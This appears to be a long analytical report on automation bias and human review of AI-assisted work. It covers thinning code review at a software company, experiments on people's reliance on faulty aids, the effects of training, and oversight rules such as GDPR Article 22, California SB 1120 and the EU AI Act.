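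The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times, and some stricter methods suggest a smaller gain. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause, and their number grew only 1.5 times while the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times.

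The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the human review figures into rough counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
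| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People wrote more reviews with comments than before, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. To restore the old share of commented reviews, reviewers would have to write nearly twice as many as they do now.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Three a month is few enough that reviewers could presumably have commented on more if they had spent less time writing code. But the goal counted only merged pull requests, so reading a colleague's code closely added nothing to an engineer's own count and delayed increases in the company's.

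A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. About half of pull requests were approved this way even before the goal. The company's records don't show how long reviewers spent reading, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so there was more to read.

Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's code more than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After June 2025, pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. If misplaced trust in AI had been the main problem, reviewers would probably have approved its code more easily. Human review became thinner as the total volume grew, which fits a shortage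 of time better. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the labelled pull requests may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

The company cleared its backlog, and the overall time from first commit to merging recovered, because more changes skipped reviews with comments. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI review and approve some changes automatically. Pull requests that did receive reviews with comments still took longer to merge than before output rose sharply. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours before the rise, about 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026.

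Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI probably doesn't fully explain their low rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

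### Why few reverts may not mean few errors

The usual signs of trouble hardly changed, even though lighter review should let more errors through. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because a company that reviews less strictly will merge more bad code. The revert rate is more informative, since developers revert code after finding a problem. A low revert rate could mean that the code was good, that the automated reviewers caught the errors people used to catch, or that the changes people didn't review were mostly safe.

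A low revert rate could also mean that nobody has found the errors yet. Suppose 2% of changes have to be reverted, and the errors take three months to find. A company that merges 100 changes a month reverts two of them. If it starts merging 200 a month and 4% of them are bad, it will still revert only two a month for the first three months, so its revert rate will fall from 2% to 1% while its code gets worse. After that, it will revert eight a month, or 4%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data ended in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. Fewer people had read that code, so its errors may take longer to find.

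The data on bug fixes are also ambiguous. The researchers' model implies that developers' use of AI by April 2026 was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have been clearing old bugs or repairing new ones. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other changes, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than busy repairing AI's mistakes. But this test misses bugs that a colleague fixed and bugs found after two weeks, the longest period the researchers checked.

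He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they can't rule out hidden harms. That seems right. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of merged changes that nobody reviewed, alongside a sample from before the goal. If the engineers found serious errors equally often in both, the company would have good reason to think it had lost little by skipping those reviews.

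### What people do with the time they save

The software company had an ambitious output goal, so its developers were unlikely to keep much saved time free. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers a much wider range of workplaces. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

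People who had used chatbots for work saved an average of 3.0% of their working time, or about 14 minutes in an eight-hour day, which is enough time for the claims reviewer to check two recommendations. The average ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. These figures come from workers' own rough estimates of the time they saved with 2024 chatbots, and people with current tools may save much more.

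Of the users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks and 29% spent more time on the same tasks. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% had more leisure. These are percentages of users, not of the time saved, and they add up to more than 100% because users could give several answers.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on recorded working hours, even among people who used chatbots every day, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2%. If users had taken all the time they saved as shorter recorded hours, those hours should have fallen by about 3%. The records could miss people on fixed salaries who left early without reporting it, but few people said they had gained leisure.

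The survey's categories do not separate checking from other work, so some of the saved time may have gone to checking. About 8% of users said chatbots had given them entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot or offered training. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure its use met ethical and legal standards. These tasks are evidence that people do some checking and that the tools create work that uses up part of the time they save.

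This work can also fall on people who saved no time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. For example, when a student saves time by having a chatbot write an essay, the teacher spends time working out who wrote it.

### How expectations rise without an order

Employees may fill the saved time even when nobody tells them to. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months, in research featured in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Ye regularly observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews.

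Ye described three changes in an interview with Laura Counts of the university's Haas School of Business. People took on work that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled time that used to be a break. They kept several tasks going at once, for example by running AI in the background while they reviewed code. Many did this without being asked. They often enjoyed it at the time but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

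Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which extra effort raises output, and managers and colleagues come to expect the higher output as standard. A reviewer who clears 80 claims a day because she is excited about the new software may be given 80 as next year's target. She then has four minutes to check each claim instead of six, even though nobody decided to reduce her checking time.

Ye also warns that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors. This is plausible because people in the flight simulations missed more failures when they had other tasks. However, the interview gives no error counts. The study covers one company and has no comparison group without AI, so it is better evidence of how work can expand than of how often it does.

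In an Owl Labs survey of 2,014 full-time employees in the United Kingdom, 57% said AI had raised expectations of how much they should get done in a day, according to Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026). Owl Labs sells technology for hybrid working and has a commercial interest in how people see the modern office. The figure reflects what employees believe, which may differ from what their managers expect.

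### Keeping the time free

None of these studies describes an employer that set aside the time saved by its tools for checking. Ye suggests that companies take a short pause before major decisions, during which someone must raise a counterargument, and that they protect periods of uninterrupted work. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly they review it, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, so that the choice does not depend on who is busy.

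Having no output target may not be enough to keep saved time free, because the employees whom Ye observed often expanded their work unasked. The software company provides weaker evidence of the same tendency. Its output hardly changed when the chief technology officer announced the goal, but rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. Every developer worked under the same goal, so we can't tell what they would have done with the tools and no goal. Still, a company that wants people to use saved time for checking probably has to say so and count the checks.

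Output can still rise when some of the saved time is reserved for checking. If the insurer wants its reviewer to check half of her claims, each claim takes an average of five minutes, two for processing and three for checking. She can handle 96 claims a day, 60% more than before the software. The insurer might reasonably prefer this to 60 fully checked claims, since policyholders would get their decisions sooner. But it has to choose the number of claims and the share to check together, because each limits the other.

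An insurer that buys a faster tool still has to set a workload that leaves time for checking. Suppose a reviewer processes 240 claims a day at two minutes each and checks none. Software that cuts processing to one minute would free 240 minutes, enough to check 40 claims, or one in six. Lowering the target to 120 claims would free the same 240 minutes with the old software, and the 40 checks would then cover one claim in three. If the insurer bought the new software but raised the target to 480 claims, the reviewer would gain no time.

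## What training changes

An insurer that keeps its caseloads high can still try to train its reviewers to use their time better. Training can mean warning staff about automation bias, teaching them how the tool works, letting them practise with a tool that sometimes fails, or making them better at the job itself. The table shows which part of the checking rule each kind of training could improve.

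| Training | What it could improve | Example for the claims reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about automation bias | Her rough idea of how often the software errs | "The software can be wrong, so check it" |
| Lessons on how the tool works | Her estimate for each type of claim | The software reads billing codes but not doctors' letters |
| Practice with a tool that fails | Her estimate for the kinds of failure she has seen | She comes across two wrong denials in a practice batch |
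| Practice in the job itself | The chance that a check catches an error, and the time a check takes | She learns where policies list their exclusions |

Warnings, lessons and practice with failures mostly change what the reviewer believes about the software. Under the deadline in the earlier example, a check would seem worthwhile to her only if she believed the software was wrong more than 8% of the time, and the true error rate was 5%. So a course on the software's accuracy could make her check everything under that deadline only by exaggerating the error rate.

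Greater skill in the job can make a check worthwhile under the deadline if it makes her faster. If practice cut a check from six minutes to three, it would cost $2.40 and still save $3.00, so she should make it. Catching 80% of errors instead of 60% would not be enough without an increase in speed, because a check would save $4.00 but still cost $4.80.

### Warnings and practice with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared people who had only heard that a tool could fail with people who had also seen it fail. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings. They also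 had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random.

All the students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During this practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and handled all ten correctly for the rest. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th and last.

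| | Warned only | Warned, and saw missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute before an alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were small, and 18% is apparently two people out of 11, but the gap at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Every student got the warning, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it clearly left most of them unprepared. The medical students studied by Lyell and colleagues also mostly missed the unsafe medicines, despite instructions to double-check.

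By the second missed fault, the students who had only heard the warning did almost as well as those who had attended the practice session, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure. Planting failures in training lets students learn it without the damage a real failure can do.

Seeing the aid miss faults did not make students more suspicious of its diagnoses. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the same share of each group followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Participants who had seen these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not check the system more while the aid reported no fault. Other researchers had found that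 distrust of one function spreads to the rest of a system, but that did not happen here. A claims reviewer who has practised catching wrong denials may therefore still miss a fraudulent claim that the software pays without flagging it, unless her training also includes such claims.

One in five of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading that contradicted it. That is only three or four people, but it isn't obvious that trusting the aid less or having more time to look up readings would have helped them, because they needed to understand what the readings meant.

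Practice with failures can also give people too low an opinion of a tool. A tool that errs on 5% of cases will make no errors in about 60% of batches of ten, so a trainer with one afternoon has to plant more errors than the tool would really make. The students saw the aid miss 20% of faults. A reviewer who expected the same error rate from her tool at work might reject a lot of good advice, so the trainer should also tell her the real rate.

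*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states in its abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey co-wrote both that review and the spacecraft experiment, so "prevented" presumably means "eliminated". His results support the narrower claim that seeing a tool fail in one way makes people watch for that kind of failure.

### Twenty hours of lessons about AI

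Teaching people how a tool works should help them judge when it is likely to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half got the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

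Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. So the course did not make physicians immune to flawed recommendations. But if these averages cover all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with errors, physicians still got the diagnosis right in roughly 62% of the flawed cases.

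The trial doesn't show whether the course helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that every participant had taken it. Physicians without the course might have lost 14 points to the same errors, as the trained physicians did, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the course's effect would have required giving flawed recommendations to an untrained group as well.

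A lack of knowledge about AI may not be why people rely on it too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. If physicians defer to any adviser when they are unsure, teaching them about language models would address only part of the problem.

Teaching people how accurate an automated aid is can lead them to check it less. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Telling them the true figure would have raised their opinion of the aid and given them less reason to look at the gauges.

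Medical schools have started to teach the subject anyway. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), researchers piloted a lecture for second-year medical students on what AI can and cannot do, followed by an exercise with a chatbot. They note that few empirical studies have evaluated automation bias at this stage of medical training.

### Expertise in the job

People who are better at a job should catch more of a tool's errors, because they can compare its output with their own sounder judgement. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, then gave their own rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the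 next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a big difference only when the suggestion was wrong. When it was right, the three groups were within three points of each other. A hospital that judged its radiologists on ordinary days, when the tool is nearly always right, could easily conclude that novices with AI are as good as experts.

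Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong advice may not have caused the whole drop, because the experiment compared it with right advice, not with unaided work. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of images correctly alone, for example, right suggestions would have added about 20 points and wrong ones taken away about 40. The experiment also can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose, because no patient's treatment depended on the ratings and the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, which Sánchez calls far more than for systems in clinical use.

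An eye-tracking experiment in the same review does include unaided work. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

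Experience is also hard to reproduce in a training programme. The very experienced radiologists presumably had years of practice, and they may differ from beginners in other ways, for example because weaker colleagues moved on to other work. The more experienced pathologists also gave the AI's advice slightly less weight, but neither result shows what a few weeks of extra practice would do for a beginner.

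Skill may also fade once people work with a tool every day. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop may be an early sign of dependence, or the patients may have differed between the two periods, because they weren't randomly assigned. If it is a loss of skill, a single course at the start of someone's career won't be enough. Sánchez suggests regular practice without AI, but nobody has tested whether that improves diagnosis.

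### The case for training

Training takes little time compared with what it might save. A 20-hour course takes two and a half working days, or about 1% of a working year. If it cut the claims reviewer's checks from six minutes to three, and she made 40 checks a day, she would save two hours a day and make up the 20 hours in ten working days. None of these experiments measured whether training makes checks faster, so an employer would have to time some checks before and after the course.

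Training can also help people who rely on a tool too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez treats as the best evidence on AI and open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those who had GPT-4 scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians with GPT-4 may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A course could address both problems, though the trial did not test either explanation.

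*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had received training in AI. The trial ended in May 2025. Its registration appears to be Akhtar's *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (2025), which specifies at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. Physicians who could consult the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who had only conventional resources.

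Physicians gained two points without a course and more than 27 with one, but neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may not explain the whole difference. The Pakistani physicians also had far more to gain from any help, because they scored 42.6% without a model, compared with 74% for physicians in the other trial. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so even they did not use some of its good advice.

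A course that corrects underreliance may also increase overreliance. If a course persuaded Ben, the suspicious reviewer in the earlier table, to accept everything, his wrong decisions would fall from 25 to 10, but he would accept 10 of the tool's errors instead of 5. An insurer that measured only overreliance would think the course had failed.

### Training without time to check

A trained person may know that a tool makes errors and how to find them, but still accept them because checking takes time. Suppose the claims reviewer has 120 claims a day, the tool's recommendations are wrong on six of them, and she has 240 minutes left for checking, all of which she already uses. The table shows what different kinds of training could do for her.

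| Training | Claims she checks | Errors a check catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 at random | 60% | 4.8 |
| Warning that the software errs | 40 at random | 60% | 4.8 |
| Lesson on which claims it gets wrong | 40, chosen | 60% | 3.5 |
| Practice that halves the time per check | 80 at random | 60% | 3.6 |
| Practice that also improves her eye for errors | 80 at random | 80% | 2.8 |

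The warning doesn't help because she has no time left to act on it. The lesson helps because she learns which claims to check in the time she has. In this example, the software can't read doctors' letters, and the 30 claims with letters contain four of the six errors, so she checks those 30 and ten of the others. Practice in the job helps because she gets more done in the same time. At 240 claims a day she had no time for checking, so a course would help only if it also made her faster at processing claims.

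The experiments on training don't test this arithmetic. The engineering students all had the same side tasks. The physicians with flawed recommendations had 75 minutes for six cases, or 12.5 minutes each. In the other Pakistani trial, which allowed the same 75 minutes for up to six cases, physicians took about ten minutes per case with or without the model. So the physicians who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training were probably not severely short of time, and those with a waiting room full of patients might do worse.

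An insurer could test this by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to a course and, separately, half to 60 claims a day instead of 120, with the same share of planted errors for everyone. The checking rule predicts that a course that warns reviewers would help mainly those with 60 claims, who have time to act on the warning, while one that speeds up their checks through practice would help both groups. If the warning worked just as well at 120 claims, the busy reviewers must have had more time for checking than they were using.

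## Rules that require human review

An insurer decides how many claims its reviewers handle and what training they get, unless the law limits these choices. Some laws require only that a person make or sign the decision, while others set conditions for the review, such as the reviewer's training or authority. A regulator could also require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

| Rule | What the insurer has to show | How errors could still get through |
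|---|---|---|
| A person must sign | A qualified person approved each decision | She signs without opening the file |
| Review must meet set conditions | The reviewer had the required training, authority or time | She has the time but doesn't use it, or looks and misses the error |
| Review must pass a test | Reviewers caught enough known errors | The test errors were easier to spot than real ones |

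The laws below mostly combine a signature with a few conditions. None of them sets a share of errors that reviewers have to catch.

### When a person has to take part

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three grounds on which Article 22 allows such decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. The company must also provide safeguards, such as the right to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

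Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer, and a reviewer who approves everything quickly costs the least. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidance requires oversight to be meaningful, not just symbolic. The Dutch government quoted the guidance in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

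The EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. According to Eerste Kamer (2025), a Dutch senate document, the court ruled that a decision that depends mainly on an automated score counts as automated even if a human makes the final decision. A bank whose staff almost always follow the score may therefore be breaking the law, even if an employee signs every refusal.

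California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may use software in the process, but it may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients, and they must review its performance periodically.

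The law requires the professional to consider the patient's history, not just sign the decision. A doctor who spent about a second on each claim, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, could hardly have considered it. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it does not stop an insurer from rating its doctors on speed. The section of the code it amended also sets deadlines for insurers to answer treatment requests. Patients benefit from quick answers, but an insurer with too few doctors can meet those deadlines only by shortening each review.

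In September 2026 California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban may still allow a manager to approve an AI's list of 40 names in ten minutes, depending on how much of the decision the manager has to make personally.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has more detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. These requirements may not protect the policyholders in the running example, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of health insurance but does not clearly include a private insurer's decisions on claims.

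Article 14 mainly binds providers, the companies that make the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness gives weak protection against automation bias, since most of the students who had only heard a warning about the spacecraft aid failed to notice the first fault it missed. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes deadlines, caseloads and targets, which the software's provider does not set.

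Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). A reviewer would have little authority if using it always made her miss a target, so a regulator could reasonably object to such targets. Support could include time, since nobody can oversee a system without it. But the article mentions neither time nor caseload, and an employer could argue that a help desk and a manual are enough support.

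The Act offers an indirect way to limit caseloads. Article 14 allows a provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore specify that a reviewer needs at least eight minutes per case. It has little commercial reason to, because a rival's product without that instruction would look cheaper to run. Article 26 also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources when they implement the provider's measures. That seems to let them choose only how to provide the eight minutes, though the wording leaves room for dispute. The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles and could settle the question in them.

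For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check should catch some errors that the first misses, but it doubles the number of checks, so each one gets half as much time unless the organisation adds staff.

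None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A company that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could avoid Articles 14 and 26 for years.

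Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, according to the amended text reproduced in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*. The Omnibus cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

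The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says companies do not need a standardised course, certificate or AI officer to meet the AI literacy requirement. It expects them to consider the risks of the specific system in its context. It also recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy that leads to harm may count as a breach of a duty of care. A short course might satisfy the requirement even if it did not help staff catch more errors.

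### Time, caseload and freedom to disagree

Data protection authorities pay more attention to working conditions than the AI Act does. The Dutch authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), warns that time constraints on an employee can affect the decision. *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) reports that the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors and not just the algorithm's inputs, so a reviewer who sees only a score cannot meet the requirement.

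According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025), the earlier draft also called for reviewers to have authority to override the algorithm and for organisations to monitor how often reviewers do so. The guidance consists of questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether reviewers have enough time. That question is useful, but it does not set a limit on how many claims an insurer's reviewers should handle in a day.

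In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, explains in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show inadequate review, because a claims reviewer whose software is right 95% of the time should nearly always agree with it. A record of which documents she opened would be better evidence of whether she assessed its output.

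The most specific guidance on workload is for the EU's own institutions. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how those institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes realistic timeframes, a maximum workload for each shift, freedom from other tasks during oversight, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Under the checklist, operators should also be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

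These items address most of the causes of reliance in the experiments, including deadlines, long queues, competing tasks and fear of blame. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and it leaves the quota to the institution. An insurer that adopted it could still set a quota of 240 claims a day, which left the reviewer in the workload example no time for checking.

### Requiring proof that review works

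A rule based on results would not need to specify a caseload. The insurer could hire more reviewers, improve what the software displays or train its staff, as long as the reviewers caught enough errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explores ways authorities might test compliance with the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

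The EDPS checklist already contains parts of such a test. It suggests measuring how many errors operators detect, regularly planting anomalies, and recording how quickly and accurately operators respond. It also suggests having auditors reread a sample of decisions, for example 10%, and periodically testing operators without the system. Testing without the system could reveal dependence that a count of caught errors would miss.

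A test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 (60%), their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. Ten reviewers who each handle 120 claims a day would see 200 planted errors in about 17 working days if one claim in 100 contained one. The insurer would have to remove each planted error before it affected a real policyholder.

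The regulator would also have to count how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Otherwise, an insurer could pass by telling its staff to override almost everything. Override frequency, which EDPS suggests as another measure, can't replace these counts, because it also depends on how good the software is. EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in use until its operator has fixed it.

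The correct result is also harder to define in some fields than in others. A planted claim with the wrong policy number has one right answer, but doctors may honestly disagree about whether a patient needs another week of rehabilitation. An insurer that planted only clear-cut errors would get a clear measure of reviewers' performance, but only on the easiest part of their job.

### Green's case against oversight rules

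Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep discretion, and some require that oversight be "meaningful". He argues that all of them require oversight that people mostly cannot provide, and therefore make it look acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms. He adds that they shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors who chose the algorithm to the front-line employees who use it.

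The experiments support much of his first claim. The medical students missed most of the unsafe medicines when the alerts were wrong, and extra time reduced overreliance in some experiments but never removed it. Still, people caught some errors, and an imperfect reviewer may be better than none.

Whether a rule does harm by legitimising a tool depends on what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the insurer's software is wrong on five claims in 100, and a busy reviewer catches one of those errors, leaving four. If the insurer would have used the software without a reviewer, the rule reduces errors from five to four. But if lawmakers allowed the software only because a person would review it, and staff working without it would have made three errors in 100, the rule raises errors from three to four. If staff alone would have made ten, policyholders are better off with the software,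 whether or not anyone reviews it. Green's argument is therefore strongest for tools that are worse than the people they replace and that would be politically unacceptable without human review.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies may use automated risk selection, which picks out people for closer inspection, without a specific law if meaningful human review follows. It also required them to investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and to reassess that risk periodically. This partly meets Green's objection, because public bodies have to examine the tool as well as appoint a reviewer.

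Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human review. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could use the tool. A rule based on results fits this proposal well, since tests with planted errors could supply the evidence.

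### Conditions and liability

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that Green's criticism applies mainly to rules that require only a signature. A law can also require that reviewers get enough time, training and protection from reprisals, and it can make someone liable if they don't. UnitedHealth's promise that clinical staff would make claim decisions may not have ensured careful reviews, but it gave the families grounds to sue and a way to obtain records of the staff's incentives.

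The person who sets the caseload can also be held liable. In the earlier example, a second reviewer cut the errors that got through from 4.8 a day to 2.4. If she costs the insurer $300 a day, preventing each error costs $125, so hiring her saves money if the average error would cost the insurer more than that. If only one error in ten is discovered, each discovered error would have to cost the insurer more than $1,250. If only 0.2% are discovered, which is the share of denied patients who allegedly appealed in the UnitedHealth case, the threshold is $62,500.

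Under the AI Act, authorities will be able to fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Such a fine could easily exceed the savings from a high caseload, but the authority first has to prove a breach. A breach would be much easier to prove under a limit of 60 claims per day than under a duty to provide "necessary support". However, a limit that suits dental claims would be far too low or too high for other types of claim.

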